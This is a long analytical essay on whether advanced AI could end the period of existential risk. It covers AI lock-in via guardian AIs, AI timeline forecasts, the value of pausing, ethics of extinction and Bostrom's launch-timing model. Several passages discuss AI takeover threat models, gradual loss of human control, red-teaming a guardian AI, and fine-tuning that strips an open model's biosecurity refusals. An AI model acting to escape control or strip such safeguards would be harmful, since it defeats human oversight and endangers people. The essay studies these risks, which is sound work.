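Bostrom has suggested that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. Thorstad mentions this idea in a footnote but leaves it aside, saying that the questions it raises are too difficult to address in the space of a paper. The danger could end within a few years only through AI, so Thorstad's objections to wisdom, wealth and space don't rule out such an early end, though they do mean that those mechanisms can't support it.

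MacAskill's essay describes how lock-in could happen, following a longer argument by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in*. Suppose that one country, company or alliance dominates the world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work people can. The dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. It then gives the AGI the means to do so, perhaps by designing every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It keeps copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all. As newer AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they meant.

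Regimes have usually fallen because rulers died, younger generations wanted something else, rivals attacked or inventions upset the balance of power. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all of these causes. A ruler could live on as software, and new citizens could be designed to like the regime. One power could become too strong for any rival. Eventually there might be nothing important left to invent, which MacAskill calls technological maturity. An AI guardian could also watch for people making biological weapons, and would foresee most natural disasters. In that case existential risk could fall very low and stay there.

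Lock-in is not the same as existential security, though. It could make either a decent constitution or a tyranny permanent, and a tyranny that never ends is itself an existential catastrophe. The mechanisms that could make humanity safe for good could just as well cause such a catastrophe. MacAskill fears that likely world dictators are more sadistic and narcissistic than average.

The lock-in needn't be secure at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can count on ten years in power, uses them to secure another twenty, uses those to secure forty, and so on. Suppose each renewal has a 95% chance of success. With fixed ten-year terms, the government would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. With terms that double, it would have a 36% chance of succeeding twenty times in a row, which would carry it past ten million years. Control could therefore become nearly permanent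 even though no single step was certain. The point of no return could also come before anyone has the technology to make control permanent.

MacAskill, who makes one of the most developed arguments for permanence, thinks it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes will have such lasting effects. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much is still undecided, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI takeover. That would leave two thirds of the variance in 2100. Some of it concerns how good a safe future turns out to be, which could remain undecided long after existential risk ends. Even so, his estimate fits poorly with a horizon of years.

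Others doubt that permanence is possible. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of the blog's own case for the importance of this century, and its account of societies stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, describes a general form of this doubt, called Weak Attractors. Someone may greatly change the odds that the world is in a good state in a hundred years but hardly change the odds that it is in that state in a million, because later events keep disturbing it.

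This doubt does not apply to extinction, because nothing afterwards brings humanity back. A safe world, though, has to be kept safe. Copying an AI guardian protects it against fire and sabotage, but every copy carries any mistake its makers left in the original, and the guardian also checks its successors against that original. A small flaw in its goals, or a danger its makers never thought of, could therefore last as long as the guardian does.

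### Dangers that could outlast the arrival of AI

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the main problem would remain even if superintelligent AI did what its makers wanted, because the danger lies in the power that such systems give to whoever has them. A deep understanding of nature can be used for good or ill, as quantum mechanics was, and it may include a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nielsen's candidates include an engineered virus and mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, so that immune systems might not recognise them. An AI that speeds up science could make discoveries in a few years that people would otherwise have taken centuries to make, or never made.

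Well-behaved AI systems would refuse to help, but Nielsen expects there to be others that wouldn't. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Armies and intelligence agencies will want versions with fewer restrictions. If a thousand groups have the means to end humanity, and each has a one in a million chance per year of doing so, the total risk is about 10% per century. This is a state risk that begins when the transition to AI is over.

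The best reply, as Nielsen acknowledges, is that people have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose, and will have AI to help them. Someone in 5000 BCE who learned that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would have expected ruin, yet law and government improved enough to prevent it. Nielsen thinks dealing with dangers as they arise will keep working in the short term, but that AI will strengthen weapons faster than people can improve government. No one knows whether that is right, and it depends partly on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. A virus that is easy to make may be very hard to stop, even with AI.

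Nielsen thinks other parties will build superintelligence too unless a single organisation gains totalitarian dominance. If so, both outcomes pose a problem for the view that the danger will end soon. A single power might suppress every recipe for ruin but could become a permanent tyranny, while having many powers would avoid that but leave more parties in control of the weapons. MacAskill suggests that countries might avoid both problems by signing treaties and building all their military AI systems to enforce them, provided each could examine the other's systems well enough to verify this. A balance among many powers could also hold if defence became much easier than attack, especially between star systems.

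Reaching such a balance could be violent, because the first to settle space might keep it. In a conversation published by Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, whether the country could then lock rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back. A country that expects to be shut out forever has a strong reason to act before that happens, so an approaching lock-in may itself raise the risk of war.

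Existential risk could also keep growing as AI makes people richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If AI makes consumption grow exponentially, the hazard rate rises linearly, and extinction is eventually certain. If the annual hazard started near zero and rose by a hundredth of a percentage point each year, humanity could expect to last about 125 years. Doubling the growth rate of consumption would cut this to about 89. The scenario assumes that nobody spends the new wealth on safety, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect that people will. *The Economics of p(doom)* also finds that a planner who is averse enough to risk would accept very little existential risk in exchange for growth, however fast. In both this paper and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, survival depends on whether anyone in charge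 acts on that aversion.

AI could also threaten humanity gradually rather than through a single event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms build up until society can no longer recover. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems, each time for good reasons, and find decades later that they can't regain control. A world on this path could look safe in 2030 because no sudden catastrophe had happened, yet still be in danger.

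For the danger to end soon, then, three things must happen after people survive the arrival of advanced AI. Someone must be able to control whatever dangerous inventions come next, the leading powers must reach a lasting settlement, and the safeguards must not fail or slowly cause a loss of control. Someone who gives each of these an even chance, independent of the others, would put the chance that the danger ends at one in eight. On the five-year figures used earlier, a cut in risk before the horizon would still matter about 250 times as much as the same proportional cut later.

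### How would anyone know?

Surviving for a few years would be weak evidence that the danger had ended. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the danger has ended, leaving a 0.01% risk of catastrophe every five years, and that it continues, with a 20% risk. After five years without a catastrophe, they should be 56% confident that the danger has ended, and should still put the chance of catastrophe in the next five years at about 9%. Reaching 90% confidence would take 50 years without a catastrophe, or about 550 if the continuing risk were only 2% every five years.

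Estimates of natural risk show how much evidence we would need to be confident that the danger was over. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural existential risk is below one in 870,000 per year. That estimate rests on very long records of natural disasters and on how long other mammal species have survived. There will be no such record for a world with advanced AI. People relying only on their own survival would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out an annual risk of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

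People could find out faster whether the danger is over by examining the causes of risk. Inspectors could check whether military AI systems obey a treaty, and researchers could try to corrupt a guardian AI or smuggle a dangerous genetic sequence past the screening at laboratories. Such tests could justify high confidence about the dangers they cover, but they can't cover an invention nobody has thought of, and long-range forecasts are a poor substitute. Tarsney quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions declined toward chance about five years out, though Tarsney adds that it stayed significantly above chance. A claim made in 2031 that humanity had reached existential security would have to rest almost entirely on people's understanding of their AI systems, and those systems would probably have done much of the checking.

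## How should uncertainty about dates spread the weight over the years?

If advanced AI settles existential risk, the horizon comes some time after that AI arrives, and nobody knows when it will arrive. Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress and partly because they are forecasting different events.

### What each forecast is about

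Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things that "timelines" can measure: the time until developers build a system with certain abilities, until AI has some effect on the physical world, until AI runs AI research without people, until AIs are visibly in charge, until everyone is dead, and until the point of no return. The point of no return matters most for moral weight, because human decisions after it can no longer change what happens. Most forecasters predict abilities instead, which are easier to define.

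In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, counting only AI that could also take over the world if it were misaligned. His median is 2038. His 80% range puts it 3 to 100 years away, with a 10% chance of it arriving earlier and a 10% chance of it arriving later.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated how soon AI research and development might be fully automated. In Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he put the chance of this by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, about double his previous figure, and called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". Replying to Ord at about the same time, he put the chance at maybe 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

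Ord and Greenblatt wrote in early 2026. That November, several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

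METR's findings were the biggest single influence on *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group, which includes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

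The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Paul Christiano, who has recently joined OpenAI's board, went further in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), and gave about a one in three chance that people will build superintelligence within a year if development does not slow.

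In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that within three years AI systems will set off a runaway improvement in AI using a fixed stock of computing power. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% range of 3 to 100 years |
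| Greenblatt, early 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 |
| Christiano, November | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year |
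| Erdil, November | Runaway improvement from AI doing AI research | 10–20% within 3 years |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The main dispute is about the step from automated AI research to AI that outdoes people at everything. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only AI research, so its findings give no reason to drop the view that a shortage of data from other fields will hold AI back. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks models will be superhuman engineers in a few years without becoming dramatically different in nature. By contrast, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that automation is near and moderate evidence that an explosion of progress will follow it.

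### Planning for every date at once

Ord advises holding broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. A narrow forecast leaves almost no chance that the other side is closer to the truth, even though in a dispute between equals the other side is right half the time. His second reason is that individual experts are themselves very unsure. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI equal to top experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

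Ord divides that forecast by American presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance that the AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% after that. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-thirds chance of planning for the wrong one. They would be unprotected if the AI arrived earlier, and would miss any opportunities that a later arrival allowed. Kokotajlo's forecasts have since moved earlier, but even a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028 leaves a large chance that no such system will exist by then.

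In effect, a plan needs a sum over all the possible dates:

expected value of a project = sum over dates of (chance that AI arrives then) × (leverage if it does) × (how much the project has achieved by then)

Using a single date keeps one term of the sum and drops the rest, so a small change in the forecast can seem decisive. Ord gives the example of a book that would take about five years from planning to having an effect. A planner who used only the median date would call the book worthless if the median were 2030 but see no problem if it were 2032. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so he estimates that the book keeps 80% of its value. He used to think there was no time for another book after *The Precipice*, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

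The 80% is a little generous because it treats the book as fully effective whenever AI takes longer than five years. If AI arrives in the sixth year, readers have only a year to act on the book. The method still works with a less favourable forecast. If AI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, the book keeps half its value, and a writer whose next-best project is worth a third of the book's full value should still write it.

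Ord argues more broadly that many valuable projects are slow, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. In 2009 he and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It took years to grow to its current membership of more than 10,000, and he credits the members with thousands of times the impact he could have had alone. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best about half the time after they took AI into account.

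If AI came late, the world would also be different by then. By 2035 other companies may lead, China may have built a strong chip industry or invaded Taiwan, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. People who had warned of imminent danger might have lost credibility. Ord therefore recommends relying less on approaches that suit only today's companies and politicians, and avoiding claims that would look foolish if AI came late.

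Uncertainty about the date is not a reason to relax. Ord compares a minister who picks the most comfortable credible date to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the nearby volcano will erupt next year. Waiting for certainty is no better, because by the time it came, only crude responses would be left. He thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for an early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have made the opposite mistake, moving from hedging against an early date to betting on it.

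A broad forecast rules out planning around a single year, but two people with broad forecasts can still differ greatly about the next few years. Ord gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving within three years, while Christiano gives something at least as powerful about a 33% chance within one. The share of the total weight that falls on acts in 2027 depends on which of them is closer to the truth.

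### Should early dates count for more than their probability?

Greenblatt agrees with Ord that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people should focus on short timelines. He puts more probability on them than Ord does, and says that deferring to other experts makes little difference. He also expects work aimed at an early arrival to be fairly useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at a late arrival would be if AI comes early.

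Greenblatt's remaining reason is leverage. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each person's contribution matters more. They can also target their work better because they roughly know which companies, methods and politicians will matter. He also thinks that early arrival is riskier, and that riskier worlds usually offer more leverage. People may also think more clearly about a danger that is close and concrete.

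Ord accepts part of this. He says that neglect makes direct work more valuable now, and that this effect sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. The book example shows how much the rest matters. Suppose the book helps only if AI takes longer than five years, while a quick project helps either way. With Ord's one in five chance of early arrival and equal leverage in early and late worlds, the book is worth choosing only if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as the quick project in the late worlds. If early worlds have three times the leverage, that threshold rises to 1.75. With a one in two chance of early arrival, the thresholds are 2 with equal leverage and 4 with triple. Ord notes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so some slow projects meet even the highest of these thresholds, though many don't.

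The claim about risk is the least secure part of Greenblatt's case, and he says it depends on his views about how high the risk is. In the earlier models, more risk can mean more to gain because a proportional cut removes more of it, but efforts may not cut a very high risk by the same proportion as a moderate one. If a given effort improves the odds of survival by a tenth, it adds 2.4 percentage points when the chance of survival is 50%, but only 0.9 when the chance is 10%. Efforts would then achieve more if early arrival raised the risk from 10% to 50%, but hardly any more if it raised the risk from 10% to 90%.

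Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the general claim that work has more leverage if AI comes early, and its estimates depend partly on how the value of the future varies with when AI arrives. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to a version of this objection. If much of the work should go into making a safe future better, and that work has more leverage when AI comes late, the case for concentrating on early dates is weaker.

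### A two-year degree

In *Timelines to what?*, a post in the newsletter Multiplier, Trevor Levin illustrates these considerations with a numerical example. Someone who wants to work on AI policy could start an entry-level job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that.

Levin first supposes that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033. Taking the job then gives seven years of work beforehand, and taking the degree gives five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is also worth seven. If AI arrives at the end of 2028 instead, someone who took the degree would waste it and lose two years of work. If it arrives after 2036, the degree would be worth 11.2 years of ordinary work, compared with 10 for the job. When the possible dates are weighted by Levin's forecast,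 the degree comes out slightly ahead.

Levin then questions whether the arrival of AI is the right event. People have probably made some important decisions already, and they will make others before AI arrives and more afterwards, including how to use AI to make civilisation safer. He therefore asks when the most important decisions will happen, and divides "decision importance" among four periods, using figures that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. These dates are later than Greenblatt's forecasts for AI. Greenblatt gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance by about September 2028, but only 15% of decision importance falls before 2029, and 40% falls after 2036.

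The last factor is leverage, or how easy a decision is to influence. Compared with a decision made between 2029 and 2036, Levin counts an earlier one as three times as easy to influence and a later one as a third as easy.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Importance × leverage | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13.3 |
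| Share of the total | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

Without the leverage figures, starting work at once is worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 up to the end of 2036. Taking the degree first is worth 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree is better. With the leverage figures, starting at once is worth 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, and taking the degree first is still worth 63. A degree that takes up 2027 and 2028 would have to double the student's later impact to break even, rather than raise it by 40%.

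Levin says the leverage figures are "quite possibly" totally wrong. He adapted them from a 2024 internal survey that had asked a slightly different question. The next table shows what happens if the leverage figures change while decision importance stays the same.

| Leverage in the four periods | Share before 2029 | Share after 2036 | Start work now | Degree first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1, 1, 3 | 3% | 71% | 50 | 63 |
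| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 40% | 60 | 63 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 21% | 75 | 63 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 | 44% | 13% | 90 | 63 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1/5 | 59% | 6% | 120 | 63 |

On Levin's other assumptions, skipping the degree becomes the better choice once early leverage reaches 1.2, meaning that early decisions are 20% easier to influence than later ones. He doesn't need a figure anywhere near three to justify skipping it.

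Those other assumptions matter a good deal, though. A beginner in an entry-level job may achieve much less in the first two years than later on. If they achieve half as much, the break-even point doubles to 2.4. If the degree's benefit lasts beyond 2036, the leverage of the final period also counts. With Levin's figure of a third for that period, and a beginner who is fully effective from the start, the break-even point rises from 1.2 to about 1.6. If late decisions are as easy to influence as those of the early 2030s, which means a leverage of one, it rises to nearly 2.3. In that case, a less effective beginner and a longer-lasting benefit would together make the degree the better choice even at an early leverage of three.

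Levin's sum also simplifies in a way that favours the degree. It counts work in 2027 and 2028 only for its effect on decisions made in those two years. A policy adviser who helps to write a good law in 2028 may affect decisions through the 2030s, and will have two years of experience that the student lacks.

Forecasts matter as much as leverage. Someone closer to Erdil might put 5% of decision importance before 2029 and 35% between 2029 and 2036. Even with an early leverage of three, the two years at university would then mean losing 15 and gaining 14, nearly a tie. So reasonable people who agree about ethics can still disagree about whether the same university degree is worth taking.

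Levin thinks the AI safety field's present division of effort may be about right, and does not conclude that everyone should drop long projects. A community can pursue long projects alongside work aimed at 2027, even though a single student has to choose between them. Leverage also depends on what everyone else is doing. If thousands of people abandoned their degrees to do work aimed at 2027, that work would no longer be neglected. Under Mowshowitz's test, which applies to the community as a whole, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if nothing decisive happens that year.

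### The date depends on what people do

People can postpone advanced AI, whereas the mayor in the volcano comparison cannot postpone the eruption. Several of the November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, including the one from Lifland and colleagues and Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. If a slowdown would cut that chance to 5%, someone who thinks a slowdown is 40% likely should put the overall chance at about 22%.

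Christiano's estimates of danger vary in the same way. He told Patel that the risk of AI takeover over the next year looks more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that slow them down. He wants the leading AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from thieves: "I think they should stop that right now" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Otherwise, he argues, a rival such as China could steal the most powerful systems partway through a burst of rapid progress, and the company that built them could then no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw them going wrong. A pause for this purpose would move the date and also preserve people's ability to move it again later.

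Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement or, failing that, a substantial slowdown, which people in the field call pacing. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei lists five elements that AI legislation should include in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

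Waiting does not by itself make a transition less dangerous, so delay has value only if people use the time to lower the risk. But even a small improvement could justify a long wait. In the earlier example of a civilisation that can expect to last 50,000 years once it is safe, lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 500 expected years. A year's pause that achieved this would be well worth it, even if it exposed humanity to an extra 0.2% risk from other causes, which would take away about 100 expected years.

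A pause would also change how much individual acts weigh. If it moved ten points of Levin's decision importance from before 2029 to the following four years, starting work at once would be worth 70 and taking the degree first would be worth 77, so the student should enrol after all. A similar shift would affect anyone deciding whether to save money to spend later. But the decision to pause would be one of the most important of the period, and someone would have to make it before 2029. A student who could help bring about a pause would have a strong reason to postpone the degree, even though success would make the degree more valuable.

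Belief in a close date can also bring the date closer. One reader of Ord's exchange with Greenblatt complained that AI companies reason that powerful AI may come soon, so careful people should be the ones to build it, and they should push ahead to stay in front. The same forecast can lead one person to call for a pause and another to speed up. If calls for a pause succeed, 2027 will pass without superintelligence, and many observers will probably conclude that the forecast was wrong.

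## How far does the answer depend on what the future is worth?

About 8 billion people are alive today, so an act that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 of them in expectation. On the five-year figures used earlier, removing 1% of the 0.01% risk that remains after the horizon lowers the chance by that amount. Removing 1% of the 20% risk before the horizon saves 16 million people in expectation. The earlier act therefore has 2,000 times the moral weight of the later one, even if people not yet born don't count at all.

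The value of the future hardly affects that ratio, but it matters a great deal when we compare work on existential risk with other ways of doing good. Tarsney's benchmark is that $1 million in cash for people in extreme poverty produces about 3,000 QALYs (quality-adjusted life years). If people alive today have 40 years left on average, extinction would take 320 billion years of life from them. Spending the $1 million on preventing extinction would then do as much good as the cash if it lowered the risk by about one in 100 million.

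The next table repeats this calculation for larger stakes, counting each year of life as one QALY. The last row uses a figure that Torres (2025) cites in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* for digital people living in computer simulations throughout the universe.

| Who counts | Years of life at stake | Cut in risk that matches $1 million in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 320 billion | 1 in 100 million |
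| Everyone, with later years discounted at 1% a year | 800 billion | 1 in 270 million |
| Everyone in a 50,000-year future with today's population | 400 trillion | 1 in 130 billion |
| 100 trillion future people | 7,000 trillion | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 10⁵⁸ future people | about 10⁶⁰ | 1 in 10⁵⁶ |

Deworming is a more demanding comparison than cash. Tarsney notes that the charity evaluator GiveWell rated it about 19 times as cost-effective, which would raise the threshold in the first row to about 1 in 5.5 million. Still, if the risk before the horizon is 20%, the expected loss is 1.6 billion living people, which is a reason to act that doesn't depend on any theory about the far future.

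### A vast future, and smaller ones

Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" makes the best-known case for very large stakes. Stars are burning energy that could support enormous numbers of good lives, so every year's delay in settling space wastes a great deal. Extinction would waste far more, because it loses all of these resources, while a delay loses only a tiny fraction of a supply that will last for billions of years. If a civilisation could last a billion years, one percentage point of existential risk matters as much as 10 million years of delay. Bostrom concluded that people who want to maximise total wellbeing, and who are neutral about risk, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces to this essay the belief that a risk of extinction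 from AI deserves far more weight than ordinary policy risks, and rejects that belief as a reason to go slowly.

Discounting shrinks these stakes quickly. For someone who cares 1% less about wellbeing for each year it lies in the future, a civilisation expected to last 50,000 years is worth only about 100 years of the present world. At 3% it is worth 33 years, 18 of which come from the remaining lives of people already alive, so a 3% discount rate is not very different from caring only about the living. That rate slightly increases the advantage of acting early, raising the ratio from 2,000 to about 2,300, because the benefit of cutting risk five years later is discounted more.

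Another way to limit the stakes is to put a ceiling on how good a future can be. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people living in freedom and peace. Few of us would give that up for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. A ceiling fits that intuition, but it has the odd consequence that the importance of humanity's survival would depend on how much wellbeing ancient societies had, or alien ones have now. If the universe already contains a great many happy beings, we can change the total only slightly, and for such small changes a view with a ceiling ranks acts in nearly the same way as one without.

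A limit on how good the future can be doesn't imply a limit on how bad it can be. A future of constant agony seems about ten times worse if ten times as many beings suffer it. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If utopia is close to the upper limit and there is no lower limit, even a one in 10²² chance that someone will fill all those systems with suffering could make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

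Whether the future is good or bad overall matters on less exotic views too. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and a bad one −100. If the chance of a good future is 60%, survival has an expected value of 20. If the chance is 50%, the expected value is zero, apart from the benefit to people now alive, but turning a bad future into a good one is still worth 200. Doubt about whether the future will be good therefore shifts moral weight from keeping humanity alive to improving what survivors do.

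### Is it a loss if nobody is born?

Torres separates the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct, either of which might be bad. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it killed people or made them suffer. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad. On further-loss views, the absence of later people, or of what they would have done, is also bad.

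Utilitarians disagree about whether it would be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children. Henry Sidgwick thought this would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Jan Narveson, whose utilitarianism counts only effects on people who exist, saw nothing bad in it and no duty to keep the species going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result from contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. On her account, if extinction harmed no one alive, nobody would have grounds to reject a principle allowing it.

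Equivalence views also condemn an AI takeover that killed everyone, because it would be nothing like a voluntary end to childbearing. They differ from Parfit's view in how they compare it with other disasters. If all 8 billion people die rather than 99% of them, an equivalence theorist counts another 80 million deaths. Parfit thought losing the last 1% would matter far more than losing the first 99%, because humanity would also lose everything it might have achieved. Someone who accepts an equivalence view can still think the years before the horizon are exceptionally important, but would give a war that killed half of humanity about half the weight of extinction, whereas Parfit would give it far less.

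On some further-loss views, how bad extinction would be doesn't depend on the number of future people. Extinction would leave projects that span generations unfinished, such as a complete science of the universe, and it might remove the only beings able to act on moral reasons. These losses are serious, but they wouldn't be a billion times worse if the galaxy could hold a billion times as many people.

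Torres also describes pro-extinctionist views, on which it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Most people who hold these views still object to killing people to bring this about. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if machines replaced us, a civilisation of human origin would carry on. People who count all minds equally would then have to ask whether the machines could be happy and what they would do with the universe, and nobody knows either.

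### Bostrom's risky operation

If launching superintelligence will settle existential risk, how soon should it happen? In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out the best launch date for people now alive and leaves the interests of future generations to another paper. He compares the launch to risky heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation may die anyway. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

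The simplest version of the model compares launching at once with never launching. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

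where x is the chance of failure. Any x below 97% satisfies this. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting may make the launch safer. Suppose the chance of failure starts at p and falls continuously at a rate g, and people die from other causes at a rate m before the launch and n after it. The best delay is

t = (1/g) × ln[p(m + g)/(m − n)]

or zero if the part in square brackets is less than 1. Roughly, people should wait as long as another year removes more risk from the launch than they run of dying during that year. Bostrom sets m at 2.5% a year, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years, and n at about 0.07%.

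| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the top right corner, a slip that one reader found by recalculating it.)

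The best wait is longest when risk is high and progress is slow. If progress is fast, the launch soon becomes safe enough, and if there is hardly any progress, waiting gains little. Some of the results depend heavily on ethical assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, launching now is best in the basic model. If future years are discounted at 3%, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, launching now is best again. If people also value additional years less when they already have many, the best wait is 4.4 years.

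In a fuller model, safety research can speed up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet deployed it, because researchers can then test the system itself. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and pause there for months or a few years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait, because the old and the sick have the least time left. Bostrom says none of this is a policy recommendation. A badly designed pause could, for example, push the work into secret military projects or turn into a permanent ban.

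The 2.5% death rate is too high, so it overstates the case for haste. At that rate, 200 million of today's 8 billion people would die in the first year. The actual figure is 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.8%. Most people alive are decades away from the age at which death becomes likely, and could wait several years with little risk of dying. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, lowering the death rate m to 0.8% lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years, or somewhat less if we account for today's population growing older.

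In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, readers mostly attacked the paper's ethics. Jan Kulveit objected that counting years of healthy life leaves out much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the present-people view is correct on its own, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and so is worth working out. He added that governments act more as if they serve existing citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

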